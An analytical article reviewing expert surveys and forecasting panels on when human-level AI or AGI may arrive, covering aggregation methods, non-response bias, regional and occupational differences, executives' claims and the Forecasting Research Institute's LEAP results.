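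He considered another method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If two people give 1% and 10%, their ordinary average is 5.5%. If the first person gives a probability ten times lower, 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. The drawback is that a single answer of 0% makes the combined result 0%, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

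Adamczewski could avoid this by replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones. When he replaced everything below about 10% or above about 90%, the result was similar to the ordinary average that AI Impacts uses. So the ordinary average in effect treats a 1% chance much like a 10% chance. He finds this odd for a survey that specifically asks people for the years in which they see a 10% and a 90% chance. This is a good argument against the ordinary average, but it doesn't show that the median is better, and he has "very low" confidence that it is.

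#### Pooling tasks and occupations

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling the two questions. Adamczewski combines all the HLMI and FAOL curves before taking the median. More people answered the HLMI question, so he draws repeatedly from the FAOL answers until both questions have equal weight.

He reasons that the two questions describe the same event in different words, and that the respondents' true opinion, if they have one, is not tied to either wording. AI Impacts already combines fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers for this reason. He argues that anyone who objects to combining different wordings should want four separate forecasts instead of the usual two.

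This is persuasive if the HLMI–FAOL gap is only an effect of wording. If many people in the FAOL group were thinking about when employers would replace their workers, 2073 mixes forecasts of two different events and isn't a good date for either. Pooling also can't correct a bias that affects one question. If naming the hardest job makes people too pessimistic, half of the pooled answers are too pessimistic. Adamczewski's "moderate" confidence seems about right.

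#### How far apart the respondents were

AI Impacts' charts show a few dozen randomly chosen curves, which give only a rough idea of how much people disagree. Adamczewski instead shades the area that contains the middle half of respondents' curves. For 2048, this area runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, with a quarter of respondents below it and a quarter above. He chose the middle half because an area containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the whole chart.

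For 2103, the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. A commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the reanalysis, objected that at least a quarter of the experts were certain of full automation by 2103, and doubted that those people were really experts. The author agreed that they were probably overconfident.

Most of these respondents never said they were certain, however. No question mentioned 2103, and people given the fixed-probabilities questions were not asked about any probability above 90%. If someone gives a 90% chance within 15 years, a curve through their answers will be so close to 100% after 80 years that it rounds to 100%. Some respondents did type 100% for other milestones, including more than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople in 2073. But the figure for 2103 reflects how the curves behave beyond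 the last answer more than how confident the experts were.

### Why people quote 2047 and not 2116

To see how other researchers were using the 2023 results, Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

Seven articles is a small sample, and Google Scholar doesn't list articles at random. Still, the imbalance is large, and it has several likely causes. AI Impacts designed the definition of HLMI to capture what people usually mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI", so it is the natural choice for writing about AGI. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question. The HLMI forecast also comes first in the paper's abstract, followed by the FAOL forecast as a contrast.

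The date itself may also matter, because many readers of these articles can expect to be alive in 2047, but hardly any will be in 2116. A forecast for the next century is less useful to someone arguing that governments should prepare for AGI. It also looks strange next to other forecasts. Grace and colleagues note that their FAOL date is later than all the ones they compare it with, while their HLMI date is similar to those from other groups that rely on people's judgment.

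None of this makes HLMI the more accurate forecast, because the same population of researchers answered both questions, and AI Impacts chose at random who got which. Quoting only 2047 leaves out that a slightly different question moved the date by 69 years, which is important evidence about how firmly researchers hold these views. Adamczewski worries that two separate results let readers choose whichever suits what they already believe, which is his main practical reason for offering one combined forecast.

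### Giving a range

Adamczewski suggests three ways to describe the results, depending on how much space there is. The longest gives the 20% and 80% years along with the range of opinion among respondents. A shorter version says experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. The shortest says full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103".

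The shortest version leaves out the most information. Someone who reads only that version might not realise that there is a 20% chance before 2048, which is far from negligible. The middle version avoids this problem and is barely longer. Rounding the years to 2050 and 2100 would also be harmless, as Adamczewski points out, and would look less falsely precise.

AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for future rounds, so later results may come with a pooled forecast and a range. That range will still depend on the choices behind it. By the original method, the people asked only about tasks gave a 20% chance by 2031, 17 years before his range starts in 2048. Someone deciding how soon to prepare for AGI would need to know both dates.

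## How much does it matter who is asked and who answers?

Rewording a question can change the predicted date for HLMI by decades. Changing who answers it usually has a smaller effect, and working for a company instead of a university seems to make little difference. The evidence about employers is limited, however, because only one of the large surveys has a published comparison of the dates given by the two groups.

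### Researchers in industry and academia

The comparison comes from the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed, to predict how long each person expected to wait for a 50% chance of HLMI. When the model included only professional background, academics expected a wait about 9% longer than people in industry did. When it also included age, gender, region and the type of question, the difference was about 19%. (The published effects are on a logarithmic scale, 0.087 and 0.176. An effect of *b* multiplies the wait by e^*b*, and e^0.176 is about 1.19.)

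If someone in industry expected to wait 40 years for HLMI, an otherwise similar academic would expect to wait about 48. But the standard error is as large as the effect, and the 95% confidence interval for the academic's wait runs from 34 to 67 years, so academics might expect HLMI slightly sooner than people in industry or decades later. The type of question had a much clearer effect in the same model: questions that fixed the probabilities shortened the expected wait by about 43%.

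The AI Impacts papers don't report separate forecast dates for respondents in academia and industry. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 82% of the 2016 respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, so a few did both. For 2023, Grace and colleagues compare the two groups only on what they expected HLMI to lead to. The median chance given to an extremely good outcome was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia. For an extremely bad outcome, it was 5% in both.

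People in industry were also less likely to take part. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. This would matter if they expected HLMI much sooner than academics, but it makes little difference if the 2019 estimate is about right. If a fifth of the 2023 respondents worked in industry, as in 2016, industry researchers would be about 31% of everyone invited, and weighting their answers to match would shorten a 24-year wait by less than half a year.

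In these surveys, "industry" means people at companies who publish at academic conferences. The invitation lists leave out staff whose employers keep their research secret, and they don't single out the few companies trying to build AGI. Views at those companies can be very different, as at Conjecture, but that may be because of who joins them rather than what people learn there.

### Where respondents studied

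The largest known difference between groups of researchers is regional. In 2016, the combined forecast of people who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, or by 2046. For people who had studied in North America, the forecast for the same chance was 74 years, or 2090. Forecasts from the two countries with the most respondents were similarly far apart, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

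The 2016 team defined these groups by where people took their first degree, as a stand-in for where they came from. Many who had studied in Asia had since moved elsewhere, so this isn't a comparison between Asian and American laboratories.

The same respondents disagreed much less about some individual jobs. The table shows how many years after 2016 they expected there to be a 50% chance that machines could do each job.

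| | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| Full automation of labor | 104 | 131 | 169 |

Respondents from Asia and North America gave almost the same date for the automation of truck driving, but their dates for the automation of all jobs were 64 years apart. The dates for full automation are rough, since only 97 people in total answered that question. The Asian group also put full automation five years before the automation of AI researchers, which is impossible if full automation includes AI research.

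Later surveys also found a regional gap. Zhang and colleagues reported that people who had studied in Asia expected a wait 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. As with the type of question, they seem to have misread their own result, which implies about 38%. The difference would also not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of things they tested. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else combined. The gap may have narrowed from the 44 years found in 2016, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because "everyone else" includes Europeans, whose dates in 2016 fell between those of the Asian and North American groups.

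None of the papers explains the gap, but it means that the mix of respondents can affect the result. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond, though they made up about 39% of those who gave both a region and a date for HLMI. If they had responded at the average rate, their share would have been about 46%. With an 11-year gap, that would have moved the overall date less than a year earlier.

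Regional differences may also have affected the group that Zhang and colleagues contacted again in 2019. Of the 2016 respondents who answered a second time, 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't answer again. This could help explain why the returning group's original forecast was 2062, while the full 2016 sample's forecast, calculated the same way, was 2058.

### Seniority, citations and specialism

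All three surveys that checked found that prominent researchers were less likely to reply. In 2016, respondents averaged about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,500 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents. The 2016 team called such differences small, but their own tests show that they are unlikely to be due to chance. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as the average researcher to take part.

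There is no sign that experience changes people's forecasts. Citation counts did not predict forecast dates in 2016, 2019 or 2023, and neither did seniority in 2016 or time in the field in 2023. The 2023 comparison divided people into quarters of only 36 to 65 respondents each, so it could have missed a modest effect, though an effect as large as the regional one in 2016 would have been harder to miss.

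Respondents' specialty doesn't seem to matter much either. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the other four venues. The two groups' forecasts for a 50% chance of HLMI were about three months apart. Their forecasts for a 50% chance of full automation of labor were six years apart, a small difference for an event forecast to be 93 years away.

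### AGI conferences and the general public

Müller and Bostrom's survey best illustrates how a specialised audience can affect a result. The four groups they invited differed in their response rates and in the dates they gave.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
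| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |

Participants in the AGI conferences received 20% of the invitations but sent 42% of the replies. Their median estimate was the earliest, and it matches the 2040 that people quote as the survey's overall result. A date close to 2050 better reflects the view of AI researchers in general.

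Still, the gap in dates is less certain than the gap in response rates. The mean date was 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the most cited authors, so only their medians differ. The median is the better guide when a few people choose very distant years, but 29 replies aren't enough to establish a ten-year difference. The groups disagreed more clearly about what would follow HLMI. Müller and Bostrom report that AGI conference attendees gave a median 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the most cited authors gave a median of 50%.

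Toby Walsh suspected that AGI researchers' answers had made the estimated date earlier, and designed his 2017 survey partly to check. He took his AI experts from the authors at two general AI conferences, and his robotics experts from another conference and a professional society. His non-experts were readers of the news website The Conversation who responded to an invitation at the end of an article about a program that had beaten top poker players.

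| | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The 2040 estimate from Müller and Bostrom's experts was closer to that of Walsh's readers than to that of his experts. This fits his suspicion, but the readers weren't representative of the public. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 85% of them had a degree, and they had all chosen to read about AI beating people at something. Other members of the public might give a later date or have no opinion.

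Walsh's dates also look more precise than they are. Respondents chose from a short list of years, which went from 2050 to 2075 and then to 2100, and he estimated the median by drawing a line between the two nearest options. Respondents could not choose 2061, so the exact match between his estimate of 2061 and the 2016 ESPAI forecast is a coincidence.

### What a low response rate does

Most researchers who receive these surveys don't answer them. The response rate was 21% in the 2016 ESPAI, 20% in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, and 15% in the 2023 ESPAI. AI Impacts puts the rate at only 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of whether AGI is inevitable, and criticises that team for not reporting any attempt to measure non-response bias.

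A low response rate doesn't make a survey wrong. If the people who reply hold the same views as those who don't, even 4% is enough. The error in an average is

(1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average).

If non-respondents expect to wait ten years longer for HLMI than respondents do, the survey's average wait would be 7.9 years too short with a 21% response rate, 8.5 years with 15%, and 9.6 years with 4%. These response rates change the error by less than two years, so nearly all of it comes from the ten-year difference in opinion. A very low rate is still a reason for caution, because those who reply may be unusually interested in the subject.

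A 15% response rate isn't low by ordinary standards. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate was 26%, but the analysis predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Grace and colleagues excluded about 1,600 email addresses that didn't work when they calculated their 15%.

### Are people who expect AGI soon keener to answer?

Critics worry that people who take AGI seriously are more likely to answer a survey about it than people who think it is nonsense. At least one prominent sceptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, did refuse. He told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided.

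Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their groups and pressed them by email to reply, but only three did. Two gave dates earlier than was typical of their group, and the third gave a date later than the group's median but earlier than its mean. Three replies are too few to show what non-respondents thought, especially since the most determined sceptics would have ignored the second request too.

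AI Impacts argues that its own surveys avoid most of this bias. It mainly defends the results on human extinction, which have attracted the most criticism, and some of its arguments work less well for dates.

The vague invitation, for example, mentions no risks, so people worried about extinction have little reason to think the survey is for them. But it gives the topic as "the future of AI progress", which is a fair description of a survey about timing. AI Impacts also points out that the 2023 invitation linked to a summary of the 2016 survey that doesn't mention extinction and is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones. This is reassuring about the risk answers, but anyone who followed the link would have known they would be asked for dates.

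The $50 payment helps with both kinds of answer, because it gives people a reason to take part even if they find the subject silly. The low dropout rate also applies to both. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have quit partway through in irritation. Another 492 people, 15% of those who opened the survey, answered nothing. But most of the people who didn't respond never opened the survey, so the dropout rate is no evidence about them.

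The check on non-respondents is limited in a similar way, because Grace and colleagues could look up someone's gender, citations, employer and region, but not when that person expected HLMI. Of the characteristics they checked, only region was clearly linked to the dates people gave. Correcting for it would make the forecast slightly earlier, whereas critics are concerned that it is already too early.

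AI Impacts also notes that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so the survey can't consist mostly of enthusiasts. But nobody knows the equivalent figure for non-respondents, and a researcher can expect AGI soon without having a special interest in it.

The best argument in the reply applies only to risk. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so people with strong concerns can't be producing that figure. AI Impacts doesn't give the same breakdown for HLMI dates. The nearest evidence is from 2019, when respondents who were more familiar with AI safety gave slightly later dates, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. If such people are more willing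 to answer, that doesn't seem to make the forecast earlier.

The formula for the error also shows how large the bias would need to be. Suppose the forecasts are simple averages and the true average wait in 2023 was 37 years, as in the 2022 survey, instead of the 24 years respondents gave. With a response rate of 15%, non-respondents would have needed to expect a wait of about 39 years, 15 years longer than respondents. A difference that large isn't impossible, but it is more than the 11-year gap between people who studied in Asia and everyone else, and none of the group differences measured in 2023 comes close to it for HLMI.

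Some non-respondents may have the opposite motive. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people to say why they didn't want to take part, and 12 did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they disliked what such research might lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Both have views on how AI should develop, but their objections don't show when they expect AGI.

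### Executives

People who speak publicly for the AI industry usually give much earlier dates for artificial general intelligence than survey respondents do, and they also mean different things by the term.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does, and work alone on a task for days or weeks. This is a very high standard for intellectual work, but unlike HLMI it doesn't require machines to do every physical task better and more cheaply than people.

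Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the same month that AGI was probably five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. He described it as a system with all the complicated capabilities people have. Elon Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. "Smarter" could mean anything from passing exams to running a company.

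Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but didn't say when it would. AIMultiple's 2035 date for him is based on a September 2024 essay, in which he said only that superintelligence, a later milestone than AGI, was possible.

Executives know things that most survey respondents don't. They see models before release, and they know how much computing power their companies have ordered and what their researchers plan to do with it. This knowledge should help most with forecasts for the next year or two. It is less useful for judging when robots can wire houses, or whether progress will continue once the current plans run out.

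AI company leaders also gain when people believe their forecasts. A company that needs billions of dollars for data centres can raise the money more easily if investors think AGI is close, and executives who own shares in the company benefit when demand for those shares rises. Anthropic and Musk's company xAI were both raising money from outside investors when they gave their early dates, while Hassabis, who gave a later one, works for a company that can pay for research from its own profits. Commercial interest would produce this pattern, but Hassabis also used a demanding definition of AGI, and three forecasts are too few to separate the two explanations.

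An executive may be sincere and still be a poor guide to what experts think, because few people would found or run a company to build AGI if they expected it in 2090. Surveys that rely on AGI conferences have the same selection problem, but researchers can at least count who was invited and who replied. No such count exists for public statements, and an AI executive who expects AGI in 50 years has little reason to announce it.

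## What do standing panels of experts and forecasters say?

When the forecast for HLMI fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, AI Impacts had to check whether the drop came from surveying different people. Standing panels mostly avoid this problem because the same people answer each time. Their organizers can also score members' short-term forecasts as the results come in. But members drop out, and those who regularly forecast AI may come to think differently from colleagues who don't.

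The main panel on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026 its experts' median answers implied a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057, which is close to the old figure of 2060.

### Who is on LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 as a three-year project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the initial panel of 339 experts, which included highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute looked for prominent people whom policymakers might consult, whereas AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach. LEAP is therefore a worse guide to the average AI researcher's views, but it includes people who would never publish at a machine learning conference.

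The Forecasting Research Institute also recruited two comparison groups, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their record is mainly on geopolitical questions, and their skill may not carry over to AI.

Panelists receive a new survey about once a month and explain their forecasts in writing. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as the ESPAI takes.

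In those three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry, and few were statistically significant. LEAP's industry group includes staff at the companies trying to build AGI. Employer also had a weak effect in the 2019 survey. But the LEAP questions covered topics such as electricity use and AI at work, so the groups could still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

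### The AGI question

The institute asked LEAP panelists about AGI in Wave 8 of its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen, if it does.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes AGI in two ways. The main text uses the detailed definition described earlier, which covers 90% of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation and limits the cost. A footnote describes a system that exceeds "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That is a higher standard of skill, but it has no cost limit and no explicit requirement to cover every occupation. The results are probably based on the detailed definition, because the institute refers to it when reporting them.

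The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. The table shows the median forecast probabilities for when agreement will come, assuming it comes before 2100, and the overall probabilities, which are 80% as large.

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 forecasts reaches 62.5% in 2057 or 2058. The forecast rises more slowly over time, so it probably reaches that level slightly earlier.

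This calculation treats the median answers as if one person had given them all, but they may come from different panelists. Suppose one panelist gives a 50% chance of AGI before 2100 and a conditional median of 2050, a second gives 80% and 2080, and a third gives 99% and 2040. The median answers are 80% and 2050, which would imply a 40% chance by 2050. But the panelists' individual answers imply chances of 25%, less than 40% and more than 49%, so the median of these is below 40%. The institute could avoid the problem by calculating an overall forecast for each panelist and then taking the median, but its summary doesn't report that median.

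Superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, with a conditional date of 2047. Their overall 50% year is probably a few years earlier than the experts', but the summary omits the other points on their curve.

LEAP's date of about 2057 is ten years later than the 2023 ESPAI forecast for HLMI. HLMI also requires machines to do physical work, so all else being equal, LEAP's date should be earlier. But the two surveys reached different kinds of experts, and AI Impacts averages probabilities while LEAP reports medians. LEAP also asked when its panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could take longer than building it.

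### How opinions changed in nine months

The institute has reported an AGI date for only one wave, so there is no trend to examine yet. But it has repeated a Wave 1 question about how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is for technologies as important as agriculture, and level 10 is for those comparable to the rise of humans.

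Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average rose more among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89, and barely changed among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. Of all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Two surveys of different people could have found the same small rise in the averages, but they could not have shown that some people had become noticeably more sceptical.

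On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. That is well above the 20% overall chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may be because a few very confident people can raise an average without affecting a median. Some experts may also think that AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

Another question used a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which rates the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The experts therefore expected about two decades between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that can do nearly all office work, even if AGI arrives this century.

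Wave 8 also covered attitudes to AI. Among experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. About two-thirds of both experts and the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### The dispute over LEAP's first report

The first LEAP report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The figures are therefore predicted shares of panelists, not probabilities that the panelists gave for each scenario.

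Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared panelists' predictions of their colleagues' answers to an election forecast. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it is almost certainly not 55%. Similarly, a panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose "slow" might be nearly certain of that figure or only slightly confident in it.

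titotal, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed how far the numbers could diverge. Imagine a panelist who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that the panel as a whole has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it wrongly if progress is slower. Her chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

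LEAP actually asked about the share of panelists who would choose "rapid", which requires a different calculation. With titotal's numbers slightly rounded, she expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the average of those two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which is 35%. If LEAP used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%. Neither answer is 23%, although her opinion about AI hasn't changed.

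The institute's original reading has some justification. If a forecaster gave the "rapid" scenario a 23% chance and expected every panelist to recognise what had happened, the share choosing "rapid" would be either 100% or 0%, and her best answer under squared error would be 23%. Bouchard argued that someone who thinks a volcano has a 51% chance of erupting should predict that 100% of volcanologists will report an eruption. That is the most likely share, but an answer of 51% would get a better expected score. A predicted share can therefore be read as a probability, but only if panelists expect near-unanimity and understand the scoring. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and titotal thinks others probably did too.

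The institute corrected the report and its launch post. The report now says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panelists' votes. It also pointed out that the error didn't affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted both points but suggested also asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, since readers mainly want to know what experts believe.

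Bouchard also worried that the slow scenario was too ambitious and would raise panelists' expectations of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of freelance software jobs lasting eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached this level. The objection has become weaker for intellectual work. AI in the slow scenario rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but actual AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The objection is still fair for household robots, because forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general-purpose robot until 2032.

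### Asking when the panel will agree

The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on what panelists will say in the future, but it avoids the main mistake in the scenario question. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree, instead of predicting what share would agree.

Their answers still combine an opinion about AI with an opinion about the panel. For example, someone might answer 80% because she thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising AGI if it arrives before 2100, and a 20% chance of announcing it wrongly if it doesn't. Her own probability that AGI arrives before 2100 would then be about 86%. Doubts about the panel change the estimate less here than in titotal's example, where they raised it from 23% to 36%.

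The dates are harder to correct. Nobody is likely to test a system on 90% of the tasks in every office job, so panelists would have to judge from incomplete evidence, and a majority might take years to agree. In that case, experts expect AGI itself to arrive somewhat before the dates they gave. The panel could also agree too early if a system impressed most panelists but fell short in occupations few of them know well. An error of a few years in either direction would be small compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% dates.

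LEAP is also due to end long before 2050. To settle the question then, the Forecasting Research Institute would have to survey the panel again or recruit a new one, and some of the original members will have died or retired. Most current panelists may reasonably have ignored this and answered when they expect AGI. The institute encourages that reading in a summary heading, which says that experts have "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The heading leaves out the panel's agreement and the 20% chance that the panel never agrees before 2100.

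### The 2022 tournament

The institute had used a similar question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and for helpful arguments. Forecasting ended on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports forecasts for two milestones. The first, "advanced AI", was a single system that could pass a difficult two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. For the second, participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed.

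| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% year for advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| 5% and 95% years for advanced AI | 2035 and 2120 | 2029 and 2097 |
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |

The superforecasters' estimate of 2060 matches the year in the academic surveys, but it is for a milestone that doesn't require a machine to do anyone's job. On the question about Bostrom, drawing a straight line between each group's answers for 2050 and 2100 gives a 50% probability in about 2077 for the superforecasters and about 2056 for the experts.

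The 2060 forecast isn't independent of the academic surveys either. In its written arguments, one team cited Metaculus and the 2022 ESPAI date of 2059, and repeated AI Impacts' misleading remark that the timeline had shortened by about eight years. Teams in the tournament had good reason to look up other forecasts, but doing so makes their agreement with those forecasts weaker evidence.

Relatively few people answered these questions. The superforecasters' date for advanced AI comes from 32 to 34 people, and the experts' date comes from 23 or 24, nine of whom specialised in the subject. At most 15 experts answered the Bostrom question. Larger groups answered a survey after the tournament. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and the 59 experts gave 25%.

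Both figures for 2070 are lower than the chances the same groups gave of Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists. One person couldn't consistently give the same event a lower chance over a longer period, so the groups must have had different members or treated the milestones as different events. Replacing all labor is a much more demanding milestone than convincing Bostrom, and the later survey offered no reward for accuracy.

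In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In LEAP, they gave a slightly earlier conditional date than experts, 2047 rather than 2050. Superforecasters as a group seem to have changed their views more than experts since 2022, which is consistent with their larger shift between Waves 1 and 8. However, the two projects used different milestones, and the institute hasn't reported how individuals who took part in both changed their forecasts.

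### Forecasters who follow AI closely

People who choose to forecast AI give much earlier dates. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey run by AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers, and the AI Futures Project, a research group known for a scenario in which AI transforms the world starting in 2027. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and received 421 responses.

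Respondents mainly forecast AI developments in 2025, but they also gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines that can do "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers". The median was 2030, and 90% of respondents gave 2040 or earlier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* omits the word "cognitive" and suggests that the milestone includes robotics, which would make the 2030 date look even more striking than it is.

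This date is much earlier than LEAP's, even though its definition is harder to meet. Doing every cognitive task more cheaply than people is harder than doing 90% of them at up to five times the cost. LEAP's panelists also answered more than a year later, after further progress that might have led them to give earlier dates.

The difference probably comes from who took part. Binksmith and colleagues promoted the survey through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Most respondents had some experience in AI, but 80% of those who did had five years or less. Three-quarters of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers a similar group, points out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to consider AI safety urgent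 and so less likely to join such groups.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, which "would naively indicate" that human-level AI is on track for 2030. However, this accuracy doesn't favor 2030 over later dates, because respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the scores just as well. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing about how much will remain to be done after AI passes the tests.

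### Forecasts since May 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has published at least two more LEAP waves, but neither summary includes a new AGI date. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. Wave 10, on the benefits of AI, ran from 16 June to 7 July. Many of the questions in both asked what would happen if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the median expert expects economic growth of 5% a year in advanced economies in 2050 if progress by 2030 is rapid. We can't tell from such an answer how likely the expert thinks rapid progress is.

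The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that AI would probably replace human researchers at a leading AI company in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. LEAP's median expert had earlier given a similar milestone a 20% chance of being reached by 2039.

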